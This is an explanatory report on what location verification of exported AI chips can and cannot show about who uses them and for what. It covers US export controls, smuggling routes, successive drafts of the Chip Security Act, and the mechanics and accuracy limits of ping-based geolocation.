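# What accelerator location verification can and cannot reveal about workloads

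## A chip's place, its user and its use

Location verification is any procedure that gives someone other than a chip's owner evidence of where the chip is. It is aimed at accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. US export rules restrict which countries may receive these chips. Smugglers evade the rules, often after a legal first sale, so researchers, chip makers and members of Congress have looked for ways to check on chips after export. The most discussed method times a chip's reply to a server at a known location. A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

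Location verification checks where a chip is, but the export rules stem mostly from concern about who uses it and for what. A chip can be in the right building and still do work that the rules forbid.

### Why the United States controls the chips

Developing an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, or "compute", and so does running one for millions of users. Accelerators are convenient for a government to control because they supply that compute and are physical, expensive and countable, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone can copy.

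The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. It decides which chips need a licence for which destinations, reviews the applications and keeps lists of restricted companies. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a foreign firm that resells a controlled chip is liable under the same regulations. BIS can fine such a firm on its own authority, while the Justice Department brings criminal charges. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would leave the agency without enough resources for its duties, which is one reason they favour checks that private companies can carry out.

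The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first controlled advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. A client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the long-run aim as limiting the access of companies headquartered in China to the compute for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes. In January 2026, however, BIS relaxed its treatment of certain chips bound for China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for those chips.

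Ten months later it tightened the rules elsewhere. Since 19 November 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), advanced chips have needed a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the required reports. Whether a country is a "permitted country" for a chip, meaning that the export rules allow the chip to be there, can therefore depend on who owns the chip or what licence it came in under. Two identical servers could stand in the same hall in Malaysia, one lawfully and the other not.

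### How chips are diverted

Diversion means moving a chip to a place or a holder that its export authorisation does not allow. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025). A shell company or distributor in a third country, often Malaysia, imports the chips legally, and someone then relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company has disappeared by the time anyone asks about them. The paperwork for the second leg tends to be false. For example, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the shipper declared servers in transit between two Asian countries as electrical components.

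Nobody knows how much compute has been smuggled into China. The most careful public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It puts the total by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of all the compute China had. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because most of the evidence comes from schemes that investigators or journalists have uncovered. Epoch AI had to guess what share they miss, and allowed for a detection rate from 10% to 80%. Trade statistics provide a cruder check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Customs records can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap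 that large on that route is hard to explain by bookkeeping alone.

Some buyers of restricted chips are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade through public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for a total of $1.7 million. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the country's defence industry. Fifty-six chips are a tiny share of a national total, but they may be enough for an institute that wants to adapt an existing model rather than build one from scratch.

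Location verification can detect this smuggling directly, since a response from Shenzhen by a chip that should be in Johor is evidence that the chip was diverted. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location verification would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that its advocates have underrated its shortcomings. Both benefits depend on the chip having moved. Epoch AI's estimate is limited in the same way, because it counts hardware that physically entered China and leaves out chips in other countries that Chinese customers use over a network.

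### Three separate things to verify

Avellar and Grunewald divide the verification of chip exports into three kinds. End-location verification checks that a controlled chip remains in an authorised place or country. End-user verification checks that whoever acquires the chip, or gains access to its computing power, is legitimate. End-use verification checks that nobody is using that computing power for a prohibited purpose. The table lists the methods they propose for each kind, with their rating of how reliably each method would expose a violation. They think all of these methods are feasible within about a year.

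| Kind of verification | What it asks | Methods, with Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|
| End-location | Is the chip where its authorisation allows it to be? | High: on-site inspection, random requests to send in a chip, delay measurement. Medium: remote video inspection, guided video walkthroughs. Low: checks of export paperwork. |
| End-user | Is the buyer or user who it claims to be, and free of links to restricted parties? | Medium: enhanced customer checks, independent audits of those checks. |
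| End-use | Is the computation for a prohibited purpose? | Medium: audits of how much compute a cloud provider supplies to each customer. Low: comparison of the customer's declared use with its line of business. |

A "high" rating means that a method is hard to evade for all the adversaries the two researchers considered, from brokers and shell companies to well-funded, state-backed organisations. "Medium" means that a sophisticated adversary can evade the method. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on trials. Every method rated high verifies location, and no method for verifying users or uses is rated above medium.

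A chip's location is easier to verify than its user because a chip is a single object that can be in only one place at a time, with a serial number and, in recent models, its own cryptographic key. A user is a legal person, who can conceal their identity by acting through other legal persons. A chip's use is harder still to verify, because it depends partly on the software and data on the machine and partly on what somebody intends to do with the result. Even the better-rated of the two end-use methods measures only the amount of computation. It could show that a customer had exceeded a cap, but not what a customer well under the cap was doing.

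The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has acknowledged that a chip's location does not determine who can use it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, BIS gives the purpose as preventing companies from circumventing the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, an arrangement in which the chips do not move. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

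### What a chip can be doing

A chip's workload is the computation it is performing. Most workloads on AI chips fall into a few categories.

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer a question or label a picture, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further, on a much smaller body of data, to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general image model on a few thousand scans so that it picks out tumours.

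Fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights, or a supplier willing to do the work for the customer. Open-weight models remove that obstacle because anyone can download and modify their weights. The developer has already paid for the original training, which is the expensive part, so whoever downloads the model doesn't have to. In this report, a conversion run is a fine-tuning run that adapts a general civilian model to a military or otherwise prohibited purpose.

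The unit for comparing workloads is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. Analysts count the FLOP in a whole job to say how big it was. FLOP per second is a different quantity: it describes how fast a chip can work. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that connects them:

*FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips*

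Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that the chip achieves. An H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so one H100 running for an hour at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula doesn't include the purpose of the computation. Fine-tuning a model on data about tumours can take as many FLOP as fine-tuning it on data about missile launchers, and the chip multiplies the same kinds of matrices in both cases.

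### A lawful server and a prohibited job

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia owns a server with eight H100s. The exporter had a BIS licence, and the chips have stayed at the address on the licence since they were delivered. A trading firm in another country rents the server for a week and pays by bank transfer. The firm is a front for a missile institute in a country under a US arms embargo. The institute's engineers log in from their own offices and upload an open-weight image model and several thousand labelled satellite photographs. They fine-tune the model to find air-defence radars, download the new weights and delete their files before the server goes to the next customer.

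The server passes end-location verification without a forged reply or a bribed inspector, and any test of the chips' position that week would have returned the correct answer. It fails on user and use, because a weapons institute is actually using it for a weapons programme. This might not be discovered. The Malaysian company's files show a trading firm with a valid registration. The licence that BIS now requires for data centres serving Chinese and other embargoed customers would not apply either, because Morrison Foerster explain that it covers only data centres above a threshold of total chip performance, and a single server is far below it. Avellar and Grunewald point to an older rule, under which US persons who provide training services may need a licence if they know that the work supports weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from an embargoed country.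 They could not learn this from the chips' position.

The example is invented, but the Wall Street Journal has reported a similar physical arrangement. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the report, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models home, so the chips did not need to leave Malaysia. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the story. Fortune's summary does not mention a weapons programme, so it is evidence only for the method.

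Conversely, a smuggled H100 that sorts X-rays in a Shenzhen hospital would fail the location check, even though U.S. officials might not object to that use. Place, user and use can vary independently, at least in principle, so an inspector who has established one of them still has to argue for any conclusion about the others.

Confirming that every chip is where it should be may reveal something useful about the largest training runs, since a project that needs tens of thousands of chips in one place is hard to mount where there are none. The argument is harder to make for a small conversion run. Avellar and Grunewald concede in a footnote that some of the most worrying end uses, including weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, and that determined actors might find enough at home or through smuggling. Such actors could also rent a server in a permitted country,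 and the location record would show nothing wrong.

The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the Chip Security Act, assures chip owners concerned about privacy that location software based on timed replies would not let anyone see which models a chip is training, what data it is processing or what computations it is running. By that account, an inspector looking for a conversion run could not get this information from the software either.

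## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require the US Secretary of Commerce to set security requirements for AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since 2025, and a chip owner's duties would depend on which version becomes law. The first version required location verification for every covered chip. Later versions require some way to detect diversion and list location verification as one option.

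### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 8 May 2025 as S. 1705. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. Congress listing for the House bill shows seven cosponsors, four of them Democrats.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the urgency to an indictment the week before, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the count as 42–0. In June, Huizenga softened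 the wording and offered the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, which the House published as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

Attaching measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, is attractive because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Senate was set to add three export-control bills to its version: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Chinese embassy objected to the plan. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Ripon Advance, *Several Calvert-led priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), leaving the two chambers to agree on a common text.

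Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. He gave it on 3 December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), published the next day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as describing this as Scott's first signal of support. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final defence package, so Congress had not voted on it, and anyone preparing to comply has to work from the earlier texts.

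### How the duty changed

The table compares the three main versions of the Act. For the March version, it uses the main clauses as quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author has no legal background.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the required mechanism | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | As in March |
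| Strength of the duty | No qualification beyond feasibility | "To the maximum extent practicable" | As far as the Secretary's own recommendations support it |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional for the Secretary to include |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
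| After the study | Secretary must require the mechanisms found appropriate | Secretary may require them | Secretary may require them |

The deadline was extended before the requirement itself changed. Huizenga's August 2025 draft for that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) allowed a full year but still called for a mechanism "that permits location verification". By March 2026, the requirement was to detect illegal diversion by any means the Secretary accepted.

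All three versions limit the Secretary to techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, a better technique demonstrated in mid-2027 would have to wait for the later study.

### Which chips and which companies

The bill identifies chips by their export control classification numbers, the codes that BIS uses to sort goods for licensing. The 2025 text covers chips under 3A090 and 3A001.z, computers and other products under 4A090 and 4A003.z, and anything under a successor code. An H100 falls under 3A090, and a server built around H100s falls under 4A090.

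The June text keeps the two main codes and adds 5A002.z and functionally equivalent products, but it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes central processing units and network switches. A gaming graphics card would fall outside the requirement even if it were useful for fine-tuning. The Secretary would have to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-centre equipment.

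The June text also exempts companies that only manufacture chips to another firm's design. The rules could therefore apply to Nvidia, which designs its chips, but not to the foundry that makes them. Chips inside the United States are exempt too.

It is less clear whether the requirement would apply to chips that have already left the country. Under the 2025 text, a chip must have its mechanism before someone exports it, re-exports it to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. A server that reached Malaysia in 2024 and stayed there with the same owner would not trigger the requirement. The 2026 text refers to a product "that is exported", which most naturally means shipments after the rule takes effect, though BIS could try to read it more broadly.

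### What would count as a mechanism

The June text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a security mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one, and it gives four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all the chips
- location verification by timed replies ("pings") to a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
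- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern

The bill calls the statements in the second option "attestations", meaning declarations by a company. Engineers use the same word for a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of a company that does, or satisfy the Secretary that it is reliable. The clause also calls for continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. A large American cloud provider with a data centre in Johor could probably meet that standard, but a local reseller probably could not.

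The Secretary could set different mechanisms for different regions and parties, according to the risk of diversion, so chip owners might not get to choose among these options. One data centre might have to send BIS a signed statement every quarter, while its neighbour had to run software that answers pings.

All three specific options show where a chip is, or at least that it is where it should be. An auditor counts serial numbers at an address, a company declares that its inventory is complete, and a timed reply limits how far away a chip can be. The company's declaration comes closest to addressing who uses the chip, because it concerns who controls the machine. But a provider could truthfully declare complete control over servers it rents to a hundred customers without having to describe any of their work.

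This is narrower than the aim the bill's supporters describe. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips do not end up with the Chinese military. A mechanism that meets the June definition would give some confidence that a chip had not been shipped to China, but it would not show whether a Chinese military institute was renting the chip from abroad.

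The June text directly addresses military use in one provision, which would require the Secretary of Defense to report every year on how the rocket force of China's army uses AI and exploits access to American and allied semiconductor technology. The bill does not tie this report to the chip security mechanisms, and data from them would help little in writing it.

### When a company would have to report

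Under the 2025 text, a company with an export licence would have to report promptly to BIS once it had credible information that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the licence application, had been diverted to a different user, or had been tampered with, for example in an attempt to fake its location. This would apply even if the chip never crossed a border. If the Malaysian company in the earlier example sold its eight-chip server to a firm across the street, and the exporter found out, the exporter would have to report it.

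Under the March version, a company would instead have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. This test is stricter than the old one in some respects, because the company would eventually have to report a server that went offline and missed its checks, even if nobody suspected smuggling. However, the rule must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

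In another respect, the new test is looser. The June text defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary adds. China is under such an embargo but Malaysia is not, so the sale across the street would no longer trigger this duty, though it might still breach the licence. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal to committee members before the March vote, described the bill as a defence against smuggling to unauthorised countries *and end-users*. The 2025 reporting clause fits that description better than the clause that replaced it.

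Neither clause handles the rented server well. Suppose the exporter learned that a missile institute was using a front company to fine-tune a model on it. Under the 2025 wording, the exporter could argue that the server had not been "diverted" because it never moved and still belonged to its licensed owner, while BIS could argue that it had. Under the 2026 wording, the mechanism would keep confirming that the server was in Malaysia, so there would be nothing to report.

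The June text weakened the duty again, because the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement that the March version had made compulsory. It does give the Secretary separate powers to verify a chip's ownership and location, and to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips could have to supply information for that record, whereas the 2025 text applied this only to holders of a licence or other export authorisation. Keeping the record is optional in both the June and 2025 texts, though Rehman argues that it should be compulsory.

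### Kill switches and geofencing

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing restricts what a chip can do outside a set area. The 2025 text contained no safeguard against either. It also required a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them.

The June text drops that study. It adds that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity and to any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

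The clause means that the Act does not oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. A neighbouring clause preserves any enforcement powers the Secretary holds under other laws. In practice, though, a company could expect the required mechanisms only to observe. A chip that failed its location check in Shenzhen would keep computing while BIS investigated.

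### Workload verification

Only one provision of the 2025 text refers directly to checking a chip's computation. It would have required the Secretary of Commerce to study additional mechanisms with the Secretary of Defense within a year of enactment. The topics to examine included "workload verification methods", a term the bill does not define.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, had described the general idea a year earlier. A chip's user makes a claim about what the chip is doing, such as how much computation or which dataset a training run used, and another party can check the claim. The evidence would come from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that outside software cannot read or alter, so the checker could rely on the result without seeing the user's private data.

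For a conversion run, evidence of that kind would be relevant because it would concern the computation itself. A fine-tuner who claimed to be training on tumour scans might have to show that they had used the declared dataset. The checker would still need to know what was in the dataset and why the user wanted the resulting model.

The 2025 text called for the Secretary to study each method's feasibility and reliability, its effect on chip performance, any new security weaknesses it introduced, and the likely cost of defeating it at scale. If the Secretary judged a method appropriate, the bill would have required it for exports within two years of the study, so workload verification could in principle have become a condition of export about three years after enactment.

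The June 2026 text no longer contains the phrase. The later study it requires must still examine ways to prevent tampering, along with any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. That wording allows the Secretary to examine workload verification but does not require it. Unauthorised use is also no longer among the study's stated purposes, which now include detecting illegal diversion and identifying smuggling intermediaries.

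The June text first requires an assessment, due within 210 days, of mechanisms that could verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted "or accessed". Remote use by a forbidden customer could plausibly count as illegal access. But the requirement that follows from this assessment refers only to diversion, so the Secretary could study access without having to make any company check for it.

### Disputes over feasibility, cost and timing

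The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location verification into chips would give attackers a new way into the systems that run on them, including those of allied countries. The article addresses the 2025 wording, which would have required the capability in every covered chip. The later texts meet part of this objection because the Secretary could accept audits or company statements instead, and the June version makes cybersecurity a priority when the Secretary develops further mechanisms. The bill cannot settle whether a particular piece of location software is safe, which is an engineering question.

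The industry has publicly opposed the bill, but a report from November 2026 suggests that its chip-tracking requirements are feasible. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and original cosponsor, that the requirements were technically doable. This is an account of a private conversation with one of the bill's backers, and "doable" doesn't specify how much the tracking would cost or how well it would resist a determined smuggler. Still, the report weakens the argument that tracking is impossible.

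The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) is the main public estimate of the Act's cost. It puts the cost to the government at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for ten more BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. These tasks do not include inspecting data centres, so the estimate seems to assume that somebody else would carry out and pay for any audits.

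The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill's mandates would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold in a federal law on unfunded mandates. Under that law, a condition for obtaining an export licence does not count as a mandate, because nobody is entitled to a licence. The office therefore counted only what companies that do not need a licence would spend on answering information requests. It did not estimate the costs most likely to worry a chip maker, such as developing location software, running landmark servers or sending auditors to Johor.

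Some critics of the timetable want a stronger bill. Rehman considers a year too long for basic mechanisms and points out that enhanced ones might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman suspects that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, lengthened the deadlines. The deadlines are upper limits, so the Commerce Department could move faster.

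There is a practical case for the longer period. If the president signed the June text on 20 December 2026, the Secretary's first report would be due by 18 July 2027, proposed regulations by 16 September, and the final rule by 20 December. That would leave about three months after the proposal to collect and answer public comments and publish the final rule. Under the 2025 text, the same signing date would have given the Secretary until 18 June 2027 to put the whole requirement in place.

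A tighter schedule depends more on methods that already exist. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes three as relatively mature: satellite positioning built into the chip, timed pings and geofencing. Of these, the June text includes only pings among its approved options. It would not direct the Secretary to require satellite positioning if that meant changing the hardware, and it names geofencing among the mechanisms it does not call for.

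## Measuring a chip's location from signal delay

Delay-based location verification, or ping-based verification, works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called the landmark server, sends a chip a challenge and measures the round-trip time until the reply arrives. If the round trip is short, the chip must be near the server, whatever its owner claims.

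Brass and Aarne set out the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Later proposals build on it, including an implementation outline with the same title that draws on interviews with seven academics.

### Why not GPS

IAPS estimates that GPS usually places a device within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for delay measurement. But a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so whoever checks the report has to trust both the receiver and the satellite signals it uses. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who faked them for about $200. Another team used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

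AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls. Adding receivers to chips would also require hardware changes, whereas measuring delay probably requires only new software.

Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that these services could help locate chips close to the border of a restricted country, where delay may be too coarse. The chip's owner would probably have to install an antenna.

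### The steps of a check

The system's operator first sets up landmark servers, which it can rent from cloud providers. The implementation outline recommends placing them near the main destinations for legal exports, and more densely near restricted countries. It also recommends using data centres that connect directly to local internet providers, because a cloud company's private network can add delay unrelated to distance.

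The landmarks then ping one another for calibration. Their positions are known, so each pair yields a delay and a true distance, and the operator fits a curve that converts any delay into a likely maximum distance. The outline proposes a curve that lies above about 95% of the observed pairs, so roughly one pair in twenty is further apart than the curve's maximum. This maximum is usually tighter than the limit set by the speed of light, but unlike that limit, it is a statistical estimate that the true distance can exceed.

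The landmark must also use cryptographic attestation to verify that it is timing the right chip, since otherwise any computer in the right city could reply. The chip signs its messages with a private key, and the landmark checks the signature against a certificate that the manufacturer issued for that chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for more secure AI hardware, a location check needs only a reliable proof of identity from the chip.

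Attestation is already a commercial feature. Intel (2026) documents a service that verifies Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips together with the protected virtual machine that uses them. According to Nvidia's *Installation* guide, its own verification software requires an H100 or newer chip with Confidential Compute, a feature that shields data during processing. This excludes the H100's predecessor, the A100, which is also under export control.

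Most accelerators cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's central processor (CPU) handles the network connection and relays the accelerator's signed messages. According to the outline, the CPU must not be able to produce those signatures. Some newer products put the CPU and the accelerator in one package, which limits how far apart the two can be.

The landmark sends the chip a fresh challenge, typically an unpredictable random number. The chip signs a reply that depends on the challenge, so an old reply can't be reused. Each landmark repeats the measurement about 20 times and keeps the shortest round trip, because congestion can only add time.

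Finally, the operator combines the distances from several landmarks and repeats the check over hours or days. Under the outline, a chip would be flagged only after a consistent pattern of suspicious readings, since a network fault may cause a single one.

Measuring delay requires some cooperation from the chip's owner, who has to let the server communicate with the landmarks because firewalls normally block pings from outside. Some secure facilities have no outside connection, and O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with such sites as an open problem.

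### From time to distance

The formula for the maximum distance is short:

*distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2*

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling out and back. The two routes need not be the same, because their combined length is always at least twice the straight-line distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Each millisecond of round-trip time therefore adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance at fibre speed, or 150 km at vacuum speed.

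Processing time is how long the chip takes to prepare its reply. Setting it to zero is the cautious choice because it can only make the calculated distance too large. Subtracting a realistic estimate gives a tighter limit, but the operator must be sure that the chip could not have worked faster. If the operator subtracts 1 ms and the chip needed only 0.2 ms, the limit at fibre speed is 80 km too small.

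Suppose the eight-H100 server from the earlier example is in Muar, a town in the Malaysian state of Johor, and a landmark in Singapore receives its reply in 2 ms. Assuming zero processing time, the server is within 200 km of the landmark at fibre speed, or 300 km at vacuum speed. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 13 ms at vacuum speed and 20 ms through fibre, so this server cannot be in Hainan.

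This measurement does not establish that the server is in Malaysia, however. A 200 km circle around Singapore also contains Singapore and many Indonesian islands, and a chip's licence may cover only one of these countries. A second landmark can narrow the area. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so if a landmark there also receives a reply in 2 ms, the server cannot be in Singapore, because a signal in fibre is too slow to make that round trip in 2 ms. The server must be where the two circles overlap, which is mostly southern Malaysia with a little of Indonesia. In general, the operator draws a disc around each landmark, and the target must lie where all the discs intersect (Georgia Tech teaching slides, 2022).

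The calculation does not use a remote customer's location, and the use of cloud-based chips in permitted countries is outside the scope of the implementation outline.

### Why a slow reply proves little

IAPS illustrates the method with real ping times and a landmark in Osaka. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka at fibre speed, too close to be in China. A chip in Shanghai has a one-way time of 24.24 ms, which shows only that it is within 4,848 km of Osaka, so the measurement cannot rule out China.

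The slow reply does not show that the chip is in China either. A chip in Tokyo with a poor connection could reply just as slowly. Cables and commercial agreements between network companies determine the route internet traffic takes, which is rarely a straight line, and every router on the way can add delay. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and travels 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km.

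Some routes are much slower. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, a signal could travel 35,600 km each way in 356 ms. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a delay that long doesn't rule out any location.

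Delay can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. An operator who wants to catch smuggling must decide how to treat chips that reply slowly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat a chip as possibly being in a restricted country whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. This removes the incentive to delay replies deliberately, but it also puts honest owners with bad connections under suspicion.

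The choice of signal speed involves a similar trade-off. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a limit based on that speed is secure against any network. But IAPS's experiments with real ping times suggested that this stricter test might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are nearby. Its Tokyo example shows why, since at vacuum speed 4.665 ms allows a distance of 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai from Osaka.

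### Testing the claim of 50 miles

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that ping-based verification can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but offers no test data. By the formula, assuming signals travel at fibre speed, a reply must arrive within 0.8 ms to show that the chip is within 80 km of a landmark. That time includes any detours, waiting in routers and the chip's own processing, so the landmark would need to be well within 80 km of the chip and have a good connection to it.

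Calibration can give more accurate locations than the formula alone, and some published results come close to the claim. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng and three colleagues, reports locations within 100 km for a large fraction of the area it examined, with a focus on the United States. According to the implementation outline, this took 450 landmarks. The outline also cites a European study by Kohls and Diaz that used 80 landmarks and achieved a median error below 100 km, although half of the estimates miss by more than the median.

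Excellent landmark coverage can bring the typical error well below 50 miles. IAPS cites 2023 work by Ma and colleagues that reduced the median error to under 10 km in such conditions. Rejecting a false location claim is easier than finding a chip from scratch. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a proposal for checking rented chips, uses delay to test a claimed location and combines it with other evidence from the network.

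Fifty miles is therefore a reasonable accuracy estimate for a chip with good landmarks nearby, but the evidence does not support it as a general figure. Europe and the United States have dense networks, but BIS is most worried about diversion elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues list the accuracy achievable in and around export-controlled countries as an open research question.

An operator may not need 50-mile accuracy. To show that a chip is not in a restricted place, the operator only has to show that the landmark received the chip's reply sooner than any reply could arrive from there. The table gives the time limits for three pairs of places, using approximate distances and assuming no processing time.

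| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A chip in Johor could show that it isn't in Hainan even with a mediocre connection, but a chip in Gdańsk would need an excellent one to show that it isn't in Kaliningrad.

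Checking that a chip is at its licensed address is much harder. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000 square kilometres, more than 25 times the area of Singapore, so the check would not detect a server that moved to a different company across town. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip could make the measurement much more precise. A landmark operator could in principle put one in every data centre, but would then have to protect each one from the people being checked.

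### The H100 prototype

Avellar and Grunewald report that delay-based verification worked on Nvidia's H100 AI chip in a prototype they call rudimentary. Transformer adds that the demonstration used Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund also mentions working prototypes on H100s.

None of the three sources identifies the team that ran the demonstration or gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors. The prototype is good evidence that an existing chip can authenticate itself to rented servers while they time its replies. It doesn't show how accurately the method can locate a chip, and there is no sign that anyone tried to deceive it.

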